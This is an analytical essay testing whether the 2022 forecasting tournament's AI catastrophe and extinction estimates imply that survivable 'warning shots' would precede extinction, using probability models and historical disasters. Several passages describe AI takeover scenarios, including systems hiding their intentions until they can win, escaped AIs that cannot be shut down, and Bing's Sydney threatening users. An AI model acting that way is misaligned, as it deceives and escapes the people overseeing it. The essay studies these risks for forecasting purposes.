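# Do forecasts of AI catastrophe and AI extinction imply that warning shots will come first?

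## The inference from forecasts to warning shots

Researchers who forecast disasters from artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask about more than one size of disaster. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. AI extinction means that AI reduces the human population to fewer than 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to predict rare and distant events, used both thresholds in a tournament it held in 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median forecasts of the AI experts who took part were a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction.

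Some readers find hope in figures like these. They reason that if a disaster most people survive is several times likelier than one almost nobody survives, the survivable disaster will probably come first and frighten the world into preventing the other. People who work on AI safety call such a disaster a warning shot. People expected warning shots before the tournament, often without relying on any numbers. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay that argues against this expectation, describes it as the idea that AI will cause smaller disasters before a really big one, and that people who see them will readily do what safety advocates suggest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper that models the race to build AI as capable as people, describes a limited disaster of this kind, or "Chernobyl moment", as a common prediction.

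### Four premises

Written out in steps, the inference runs as follows:

1. An AI catastrophe is much likelier than AI extinction.
2. So a survivable catastrophe, meaning an AI catastrophe that does not itself end in extinction, will probably come before any extinction.
3. The survivors will be able to act and will know what went wrong.
4. Their action will lower the risk of extinction.

The 2022 figures bear directly only on how likely each disaster is by 2100. They don't show which would come first, because they don't give dates within that period. The claim about survivors is partly about whether governments and investigators can still do their work, and partly about evidence. The claim that the survivors' action will help is true only if a remedy exists, people adopt it, and it works against the later danger as well as the earlier one.

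Each of these premises can be plausible even if the whole chain is unlikely. Someone who gave each of the last three a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give only about 34% to all three together.

The last step also combines two different ideas of how a disaster would help. The usual one is that it creates political will. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* thinks this is a mistake, and that accidents are useful mainly because they give engineers a real failure to study in detail. The commenter's example is air crashes, which investigators study this way and where the will to make aircraft safe already existed. A disaster could provide either benefit without the other. The public may be frightened into action with no idea what to fix, or engineers may understand a failure perfectly while their employers keep racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic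 Risk* predicts the second kind of outcome. In its model, a warning shot does little to slow the race unless it leads regulators or developers to change what the competitors stand to gain and lose, for instance by making them liable for harm. If competitors hold certain beliefs about their rivals, a warning shot speeds the race up. This result is about self-interested players in a model, and it does not settle how a frightened government would behave.

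### What counts as a warning shot

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety writing to a 2019 article by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The site defines a warning shot as an AI-caused event that greatly increases concern about existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The event must fall short of extinction, since otherwise nobody would be left to warn. Writers disagree about how much harm it takes. In the broad sense, an AI system that tries to seize a data centre and fails before doing any damage is a warning shot, while the narrow sense requires a disaster with mass death or something close to it. EA Forum's *Warning shot*, an encyclopaedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, uses the narrow sense and requires a global catastrophe. It reserves "warning sign" for anything that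 raises concern, such as a persuasive book, and "fire alarm" for a sign that makes the danger common knowledge, but notes that people use all three terms interchangeably.

These definitions all emphasise the event's effect. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, required the event to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive. One respondent objected that by this standard COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning about pandemics, and that perhaps no event would ever count for any existential risk. A looser definition works better for the inference. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event that comes early enough, and that people understand well enough, to prompt action that lowers the risk of a worse one.

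An early warning shot would have to come from an AI that could do frightening damage but would fail if it tried to take over. Kokotajlo doubted that this range was wide, and he thought a system within it would probably recognise its position and wait. The same reply disagreed here too and predicted that AI systems would embezzle funds, threaten their users and desert from armies, with high-profile failures recurring over the years. Much of this dispute depends on the size of event each side has in mind, since attempts to conquer a country may well be rare while smaller failures are common. The reply also granted that people might fix the visible failures one by one until the only ones left came from AIs waiting to betray them.

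People must also trace the harm to AI. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical system that runs life-support machines and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty firmware update. Lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients, and a family suspects murder. By the time an investigation finds the cause, much of the public has moved on. Because the story is invented, it shows only that such confusion could keep the public from learning about AI from a large disaster.

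Somebody must also act on the warning. In a comment quoted under the same essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Microsoft patched it, and many people treated the episode as a joke. People can always conclude from a near miss either that disaster was close or that nothing bad happened and the danger was overblown. Those with something to gain from carrying on will prefer the second conclusion. This objection is strongest for harmless incidents. Nobody could treat hundreds of millions of deaths as a joke, though people could still argue about the cause.

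This makes a warning shot awkward to forecast. A question about an AI catastrophe resolves on the number of deaths and a judgement about the cause. The resolution doesn't depend on when people understood the event or what they did next. A forecaster can therefore consistently give a high probability to catastrophe and a very low one to a warning shot.

### Why the answer matters

Measures to slow AI development are expensive, so people who expect a clear warning have a reason to delay them. If a warning would come in time, waiting avoids paying for measures that turn out to be unnecessary. But the total risk of extinction includes both extinction without a usable warning and extinction despite a warning, and waiting does nothing to reduce the first. How much a government should be willing to spend now depends heavily on how the risk is split between the two, but a headline figure such as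 3% gives only the total.

People on both sides of the argument are tempted to wait for a warning shot. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* complains of allies who keep repeating "we just have to hope for warning shots", and Gwern complains of sceptics who promise to care once one has happened. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against waiting, arguing that a warning helps only those who have prepared for it. Expecting a warning can also be a reason to start work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, considers how a warning shot might trigger a halt to AI development. Its open questions include which events would matter to which decision-makers, and what turns a warning into useful change.

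### How forecasters put numbers on events that have never happened

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so researchers can't calculate a frequency from past cases. Instead, they ask people for probabilities and reasons. Some of these people are AI specialists, and others are superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions that have resolved. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which presented the results of the 2022 tournament, notes that superforecasters earned this record over short time horizons, not over periods as long as the one to 2100.

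Ordinary forecasting contests reward accuracy once the answer is known, so they don't work for questions that take eighty years to resolve, and they can't reward a correct forecast of extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring instead. The organisers randomly assign strong forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median judgement, so scores are available within days. If nobody can collude, the best way to predict the other team's median should be to study the question carefully and report one's own best estimate. The method still rewards agreement with able people, and Karger and colleagues call it a "silver standard" compared with the gold standard of real outcomes. Hadshar finds too little evidence to say whether good reciprocal scores go with accuracy over decades. The record so far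 also doesn't show which group to trust on the long-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

A forecast also needs a question that someone could eventually answer yes or no. For disasters, this requires fixing a severity threshold in advance, meaning how many people must die or how much damage must occur, and over what period. Thresholds can differ enormously, even within one survey. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked about both an AI catastrophe and a major harm event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or at least $100 billion of damage. The death toll for a catastrophe, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the death toll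 for a major harm event.

Public discussion often leaves out the thresholds. People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" to mean their personal probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. In September 2026, when the subject reached a mass audience, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* presented two estimates together. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. The difference between these figures does not measure the chance of a survivable disaster, because they come from different people answering different questions.

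Even with exact thresholds, the two probabilities in the inference overlap, because nearly every AI extinction is also an AI catastrophe. Suppose that just under a tenth of the people alive died in every five-year period from 2022 to 2100, and that no children were born. More than a billion people would still be alive in 2100. A fall to 5,000 by then must therefore include a five-year period in which at least a tenth of people die. The exceptions concern the cause of death. If AI somehow ended human births, most people would die of old age, and a judge might not count their deaths as caused by AI. Apart from such cases, the 12% for catastrophe already contains the 3% for extinction, so adding them would count extinction twice. In almost any extinction, a tenth of humanity also dies before the last survivors do, but those deaths give no warning if the rest die in the same week.

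Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event supposing that another has happened, also bear on the inference. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave AI catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a method for choosing which events to condition on. Experts build simplified networks of linked events, and the researchers look for nearer-term events that are informative about the distant one. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on a public forecasting site, paired four such events with the question of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

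In principle, the same method could test whether a disaster would make extinction less likely, by comparing forecasts of extinction with and without an earlier disaster. But the comparison would combine two effects. A disaster might lead people to protect themselves, which would lower the risk, and it might also reveal that AI was more dangerous than they had believed, which would raise their estimate of the risk.

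Citing low estimates of catastrophe as evidence for warning shots can also be circular. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey wrote that they expected warning events to bring in protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. They had already assumed that warnings would come and would work when they made their estimates, so those estimates are not evidence that warnings will come.

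So the inference has to be tested against particular disasters. For it to hold, the survivable event would have to come years, not days, before the one that ends humanity. The survivors would need working institutions and enough evidence to find out what had gone wrong. The lesson would also have to apply to the later danger. A world that had learned to keep AI-designed pathogens out of the hands of terrorists might still be defenceless against an AI system pursuing its own aims.

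## The 2022 tournament: what the gap does and does not show

The 12% and the 3% come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other large risks. (Hadshar's introduction swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts, which must be a slip, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.) Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the figures are a historical record. The inference starts from the gap between the 12% and the 3%, meaning the probability of AI catastrophe minus the probability of AI extinction, as given by the same forecasters for the same period.

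### How the tournament worked

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what the other teams had written and could revise once more. Everyone had to answer the main extinction and catastrophe questions, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The organisers spent about six months on definitions because they had found that earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered everything from annoyance to extinction.

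The tournament offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, payable once the answers were known, according to Clancy (2024), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts. For later dates, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

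Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They think participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when no result that could prove them wrong is due for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

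### The AI forecasts and how they have aged

These are the median forecasts from Hadshar's account, with about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answering.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

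The group of about 30 people was small and probably unusual. Readers who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

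Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a companion survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject before or were used to working with probabilities, but nobody had measured it. In the interview, Karger says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events, because most of what they know about good forecasting comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. This is a particular problem for the gap because the extinction figure is the smaller of the two and therefore probably the less reliable.

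Some of the short-run questions now have answers, and the participants did badly on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* looked at three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the date of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. A year later several systems got a perfect score, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that more recent forecasts also underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters were again further off than experts.

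The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-run risk. People who expected slow progress on benchmarks did not reliably think AI was safe. The resolved questions therefore give little reason to conclude that the experts were right about extinction too.

Some participants also estimated how faster progress would change the risk of extinction. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters gave the chance of extinction by 2100 supposing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Their median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts who answered went from 2% to 6%. Hadshar gives no matching figures for catastrophe, so these answers don't show whether the gap would have widened or narrowed. Forecasts also have not simply risen as AI has become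 more capable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts polled more recently put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, while the tournament's AI experts had put it at 5%.

### Why forecasters expected survivors

In *The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out the participants' reasoning. He noted that their doubts about whether very powerful AI would arrive could explain their low catastrophe figures, but not why their extinction figures were even lower. He concluded that they must have believed there was a fair chance of AI killing many people without killing everyone. He suggested three ways this could happen. Humans might fight a war against AI and win. AI might cause a disaster that no AI intended, for example by helping terrorists build a biological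 weapon. Or AI might defeat humanity and let some people live.

Alexander pieced this together from other forecasts on Metaculus and admitted to fudging a good deal. His conclusion hardly depends on the fudging, since anyone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than extinction must expect some catastrophes to leave survivors. But his three stories have very different implications for warning shots. After a war that humans win, people would be certain that AI can attack them. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, they might learn a good deal about controlling pathogens. If humans lost the war, the survivors could do nothing with what they had learned, yet this outcome counts towards the gap just as the other two do.

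Each team also wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes these summaries at length. One team reported that the most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people is incredibly difficult. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to tribes with no contact with the outside world. Several teams doubted that an AI would bother to hunt such people down, since they pose no threat to it. One compared them to raccoons, which are not our rivals and which nobody has set out to exterminate. Another team wrote that nuclear weapons and pathogens could empty the cities, but that isolated groups would be harder and harder to reach.

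Some of the reasons fit Alexander's stories quite well. One team expected the militaries of the United States, Russia, China and other countries to attack an AI while it was still trying to take control of mines and chip factories. Another thought AI would want to control people rather than destroy them, because they might be useful. A third listed ordinary, limited AI used in war, laboratories, or food and energy supply, which could cause a disaster without being hostile.

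The more worried participants answered that an AI could cause extinction without hunting people down. It might lower the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, and either change would kill remote tribes along with everyone else. Rival AI systems might also wipe humanity out while fighting each other.

Almost all of this is about how thorough an AI disaster would be. The argument from remote tribes is a good reason to think extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but it gives little reason to expect a warning. Suppose AI kills everyone except a few hundred thousand people in deserts and forests. The extinction question resolves "no" and the catastrophe question resolves "yes", so this outcome is part of the gap. A survivable catastrophe can leave anything from about 5,000 people to more than seven billion alive,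 and a world at the bottom of that range has no governments or laboratories left to learn from it.

The tournament had no question about how the probability was spread across that range, but other forecasts in Hadshar's comparison table give a hint. Metaculus gave a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would reduce the population by more than 10% by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that one would reduce it by more than 95%. If the same people made both forecasts, they thought a disaster that passed the 10% mark had an almost 50% chance of passing 95%. An older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, also in the table, shows no gap. It put the chance of superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 at 5%, the same as the chance of it causing extinction.

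The tournament's gap between AI catastrophe and AI extinction also looks less reassuring when compared with the much wider gap for nuclear war. Superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance by 2100 and nuclear extinction 0.074%, which implies a less than 2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end humanity. Their forecasts for AI imply an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would do so, and the AI experts' forecasts imply 25%.

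### What the gap measures

Subtracting one median from the other gives a gap of 9 percentage points for the AI experts and 1.75 for the superforecasters. These gaps need not match the gap in a typical forecaster's own answers. For example, if three forecasters gave catastrophe and extinction probabilities of 12% and 1%, 5% and 3%, and 30% and 25%, the medians would be 12% and 3%, the same as the AI experts', and would differ by 9 points. But the forecasters' own gaps would be 11, 2 and 5 points, with a median of 5. The AI experts' two medians also come from slightly different groups, since 30 experts answered about catastrophe and 29 about extinction. The arithmetic below treats each pair of medians as one forecaster's view.

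That forecaster thinks an AI catastrophe by 2100 could take one of three forms:

- (a) extinction with no survivable catastrophe before it;
- (b) a survivable catastrophe, followed later by extinction;
- (c) a survivable catastrophe and no extinction by 2100.

Let a, b and c be their probabilities. If we leave aside the odd cases where extinction does not count as a catastrophe, the forecast for catastrophe is a + b + c and the forecast for extinction is a + b. The difference is c, so the 9 points are the probability of a survivable catastrophe not followed by extinction.

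The inference is that if humanity is heading for extinction, a survivable disaster will probably come first. The chance of that is b/(a + b), the share of extinctions with a survivable catastrophe before them, and the two forecasts don't determine it. One forecaster might be sure that any AI able to kill everyone would do so without an earlier disaster, so a is 3%, b is zero and c is 9%. Another might be sure that extinction could only come after a smaller disaster, so a is zero, b is 3% and c is 9%. Both would have entered 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction in the tournament, but b/(a + b) is zero for the first forecaster and 100% for the second.

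The cutoff date also matters. A survivable catastrophe in 2095 followed by extinction in 2110 belongs in c, even though the warning did not prevent extinction.

### A model with constant rates

To get from the two forecasts to an answer, one has to assume something about timing. The simplest assumption is that survivable catastrophes and extinction strike independently, each with the same probability every year, like two unrelated kinds of accident. Clancy also turned the tournament's cumulative forecasts into yearly risks, though for pandemics. For the AI experts the steps are these:

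1. If an event has a constant rate r per year, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − e^(−rT). From the close of the tournament to the end of 2100 is about 78 years. A 3% chance of extinction therefore implies a rate of 0.039% a year.
2. A 12% chance of at least one event, of either kind, implies a combined rate of 0.164% a year.
3. The difference, 0.125% a year, is the rate of survivable catastrophes.
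4. Survivable catastrophes therefore make up 0.125/0.164 of the combined rate, or about 76%. That is the chance that the first event, if there is one, is survivable.
5. The other 23.8% of first events are extinctions. Since the chance of any event is 12%, a is 23.8% of 12%, or 2.86%.
6. Extinction has a 3% chance in total, which leaves 0.14% for b.
7. The share of extinctions with a survivable catastrophe before them is 0.14/3, or about 5%.

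The superforecasters' figures give a sharper contrast.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Extinction with no earlier survivable catastrophe | 2.86% | 0.377% |
| (b) Survivable catastrophe, then extinction | 0.14% | 0.003% |
| (c) Survivable catastrophe, no extinction | 9% | 1.75% |
| Chance that the first event is survivable | 76% | 82% |
| Share of extinctions with a survivable catastrophe before them | 5% | 1% |

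The 76% is the share of first events that are survivable, and the 5% is the share of extinctions that come after a survivable catastrophe. The two are compatible because in most worlds where the first event is survivable, nothing else happens before 2100. For a world that ends in extinction to have had a warning, a second rare and unrelated event must have happened earlier. A survivable catastrophe has only about a 9% chance of occurring over the full 78 years. Extinction comes on average about halfway through the period, so the chance that a survivable catastrophe has already happened by then is about half of that.

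In this model, the first event is a survivable disaster 76% of the time, but extinction arrives without an earlier disaster 95% of the time. So although a survivable disaster is several times likelier than extinction and will probably be the first event, it usually doesn't precede extinction. The model isn't a realistic picture of AI, but it is consistent with everything the experts forecast for 2100, which is enough to show that the second premise of the inference does not follow from the first.

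### What would raise the 5%

Letting the rates vary over time makes little difference to the share of extinctions that a survivable catastrophe would precede. The experts also gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, which imply that the yearly risk is low at first, highest between 2030 and 2050, and somewhat lower after that. Calculating the three periods separately gives a share of 5.0% instead of 4.7%. Severity also seems to grow in their forecasts, since catastrophe is about 17 times as likely as extinction by 2030 but only four times as likely by 2100. Even if extinction could happen only at the very end of the century, after any survivable catastrophe, the share would be just 9%, because as long as the two kinds of event are independent, it can't exceed the chance that a survivable catastrophe happens at all.

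A shared cause matters much more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be dangerous in some lasting way, and that otherwise neither catastrophe nor extinction can happen. To keep the overall forecasts at 12% and 3%, the dangerous world must have a 60% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance of extinction. When the same model is applied to that world, a survivable catastrophe comes before 29% of extinctions. The share is higher because extinction can now happen only in the dangerous world, where survivable catastrophes are common. If severity also grows, so that extinction in that world becomes possible only at the end of the century, the share rises to 53%.

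One can reasonably argue that warning shots will come first, but the argument has to rest on the claim that the same fault in AI would cause small disasters early and large ones late. The tournament's percentages aren't evidence for or against that claim. Humanity might also be easier to wipe out in an already damaged world, which would raise the share without giving anyone a useful warning.

Other assumptions push the share down. If AI systems too weak to win would wait, as Kokotajlo suspected, the shared cause would produce no early disaster. A survivable catastrophe might also wreck the chip factories and power grids that advanced AI needs, which would make later extinction less likely even if the survivors had learned nothing.

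Forecasters who expect much more danger overall also get higher shares from the independent model. Someone who gave catastrophe 60% and extinction 15%, without assuming any shared causes, would also arrive at 29%. This has an odd consequence for the optimistic reading of the tournament, because under this model lower forecasts of disaster imply a lower chance that a warning would come before extinction.

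### Counting the warnings twice

Even if warnings do come, that alone doesn't justify lowering the 3%, because the participants were forecasting what would actually happen, including whatever they expected people to do along the way. An expert might think extinction would have a 6% chance if nobody reacted to earlier disasters, but expect people's reactions to halve the risk, and so forecast 3%. A reader who halves that again to 1.5%, because a smaller disaster would frighten governments into action, has counted the same reaction twice.

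It is hard to tell how much the participants had already allowed for people responding to a disaster. Hadshar's list of the teams' arguments for low risk includes successful regulation, a growing field of AI safety, and people refusing to give AI control of critical systems because they would see the danger. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger likewise recalls that the less worried participants were more confident that regulation or collective action would keep risky systems out of use. Some of them may have imagined that a disaster would persuade people to act, while others may have expected governments to act without one. The tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction, and those in the follow-up survey were conditional on very capable AI arriving, not on people heeding or ignoring a disaster.

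A reader may still have good reason to think the participants underrated warnings, and can then lower the figure by the amount they missed. But someone who thinks governments would fail to act on a warning should raise the imaginary expert's 3% back towards 6%.

Suppose instead that the experts had not accounted for any learning, so its effect would not be counted twice. In the constant-rate model, learning from survivable catastrophes could then at most prevent every extinction that would have followed one. That would remove b (0.14 percentage points) and lower the chance of extinction from 3% to 2.86%. In the dangerous world with a shared cause and constant rates, the same perfect response would lower it to about 2.1%.

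The gap also includes cases where a survivable catastrophe prompts a response that prevents extinction. These count towards c, along with all the cases where extinction was never going to happen. A small b might therefore mean that disasters seldom give warning of extinction, or that they do and people act on it. To distinguish the two, a forecaster would have to estimate how likely extinction would be after a survivable catastrophe if nobody changed course.

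## Whether a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity can be a warning

One objection to the hopeful reading of the tournament's figures is that an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be far too big to serve as a warning. The survivors' response would depend on what the catastrophe had left them, and they might have no way to find out what had happened and no chance to act on the answer.

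### The threshold compared with recorded disasters

If 800 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity, died at a steady rate over five years, 160 million would die each year, or about 440,000 a day. The World Health Organization (WHO 2026) estimates that 61 million people died from all causes in 2023. Adding the disaster's deaths would raise the yearly total to more than three and a half times that number for five years.

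In his post on the tournament for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubted that anything in recorded history would qualify. He estimated that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades. Other estimates vary widely. Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, compiled the worst wars, famines and epidemics from Wikipedia's lists, while Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, drew on the historical literature on the deadliest plagues.

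| Event | Years | Deaths (Steinhardt) | Share of humanity (Steinhardt) | Share of humanity (Fabiano) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 122 million | 27.2% | about 10% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 39 million | 14.9% | 0.6–4.4%, counting outbreaks to 750 |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 13 million | 4.6% | – |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 million | 3.1% | – |
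| 1918 flu | 1918–1920 | 41 million | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 20 million | 1.1% | – |

Fabiano reaches 10% for the Black Death by adding up regions. A third of Europeans made up 5.5% of the world's population, and the same death rate in the Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5%. Almost no records exist for Asia, so Fabiano assumes that China lost people at half Europe's rate, which adds 3%. Fabiano also found that Wikipedia's highest death tolls tend to be several times the best estimates, which is a reason to distrust Steinhardt's larger figures. But Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) puts Europe's losses at 50–60%, so Fabiano's total may be too low. The Black Death also lasted about seven years, so a 10% toll would meet the tournament's definition only if nearly all the deaths fell within five years.

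The Second World War is the worst event since 1500 on Steinhardt's list, and an AI catastrophe that wiped out a tenth of humanity would kill more than eleven times as many people. Steinhardt estimates that disasters on that scale happen about once every five centuries, but bases this on a curve fitted to all disasters that killed at least 1% of humanity, most of which killed far less than 10%. No modern state has lived through a worldwide disaster of this size, so nobody has direct evidence of how well a modern state would learn from one.

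### What survivors would need

Losing a tenth of its people does not by itself destroy a state. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, more than a tenth of its population, and tested an atomic bomb four years after the war ended. Medieval Europe lost about half its people to the Black Death and still kept tax registers, rent rolls and parish records, which historians use to estimate the number of dead.

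But medieval Europeans did not know that a bacterium caused the plague or that rat fleas helped spread it, and germ theory was still five centuries away, according to Our World in Data. Plague kept returning until about 1690. Europe had working institutions and more than three hundred years to learn, but it could do little to protect itself without knowing the cause.

Modern investigators know far more biology, but they may still fail to agree on a cause. According to WHO, countries reported a cause for only about a third of deaths in 2023, a fairly ordinary year. Historians still don't know where the 1918 flu began. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts how expert institutions and mainstream media quickly dismissed the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Years later, the question is still open. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen,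 AI's role would be even harder to trace, because the pathogen itself need not show any sign of it. The best evidence might be a few conversations on a company's servers, which the company might have deleted or prefer not to hand over. The cause would be much clearer in an open war with an AI.

It also matters where people die, which a worldwide total doesn't show. If most of the 800 million lived in South Asia and Africa, the American and Chinese laboratories that build the most advanced AI might survive intact and keep competing with each other. Deaths concentrated in the United States and China could include many of the people best able to explain the failure.

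Even if survivors correctly explained the disaster, they would need time to act on the explanation. A pandemic does not damage data centres, so AI companies could go on building stronger systems while governments were busy with the sick. Survivors would also need some control over the cause of the disaster. If the cause was a model that anyone can download, thousands of copies would remain after the investigation. If it was an AI system that had escaped its owners and was still running, survivors might understand it and still be unable to switch it off.

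### Whether the next blow would be worse

Some writers on AI risk think a catastrophe would make extinction more likely, because a damaged civilisation has fewer resources to fight off the next danger. Damage also makes people desperate, which can lead to war. Countries at war race to build weapons and take less care over safety.

History gives this some support. Steinhardt notes that the worst epidemics struck people already weakened by famine. Hunger and unrest in nineteenth-century China set off the Taiping Rebellion, in which drought, famine and disease then killed many more. In the most extreme case, Our World in Data estimates that the native population of the Americas fell after 1492 from about 54 million to 5.6 million by 1600. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases came one after another, together with conquest and slavery. The dead amounted to roughly a tenth of humanity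 at the time, though over a century, and the survivors could not stop more ships from coming. The diseases had barely affected their enemy, so the closest parallel is a disaster that leaves a hostile AI in place.

A catastrophe could also make people safer by destroying chip factories, even if the survivors learned nothing from it. But this protection would last only until somebody rebuilt the factories, and the chips already in use would keep working in the meantime.

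Survivors who blamed AI might ban it, and the ban would be easier to enforce because few companies can make advanced chips. The great powers have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons in a similar way, helped by the difficulty some countries have in mining uranium or building centrifuges. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by a reader in the discussion of Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), points out that AI, unlike bombs, makes its owners rich. Better software also keeps reducing the hardware that AI needs. A ban would therefore have to become stricter every year, while the temptation to break it grew.

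Past disasters have led people to build lasting institutions. The Allies founded the United Nations at the end of the Second World War, which killed about 3% of humanity. But the war also produced the atomic bomb, and the two strongest victors were soon in an arms race, so it supports both sides of the argument. Its death toll was also well below the 10% threshold, and the United States, which did most to set up the postwar order, emerged with its cities and factories almost untouched.

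The response to HIV/AIDS was more successful. When doctors identified the disease in the early 1980s, patients typically died about a year after diagnosis. International cooperation and antiretroviral drugs have since made it manageable, and the drugs prevent about 1.5 million deaths a year, according to Our World in Data. But HIV/AIDS took four decades to kill 33 million people. At the pace of an AI catastrophe, that many people would die in about eleven weeks, and researchers would not have had the years they needed to find a treatment.

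### COVID-19 as a test

COVID-19 is the best recent evidence on whether governments learn from mass death. The official count misses most of the victims, so researchers estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above what earlier trends would predict. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts them at 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023, compared with the 7.0 million deaths that countries reported. Our World in Data uses a higher estimate from The Economist, 27 million by November 2023. By either estimate, the pandemic killed about 0.3% of humanity, and an AI catastrophe would kill at least thirty times as many.

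This made COVID-19 a relatively easy disaster for states to learn from. Scientists identified the virus almost at once, laboratories produced vaccines within a year, and governments kept functioning. If states failed to learn from it, the reason can't be that their institutions were in ruins.

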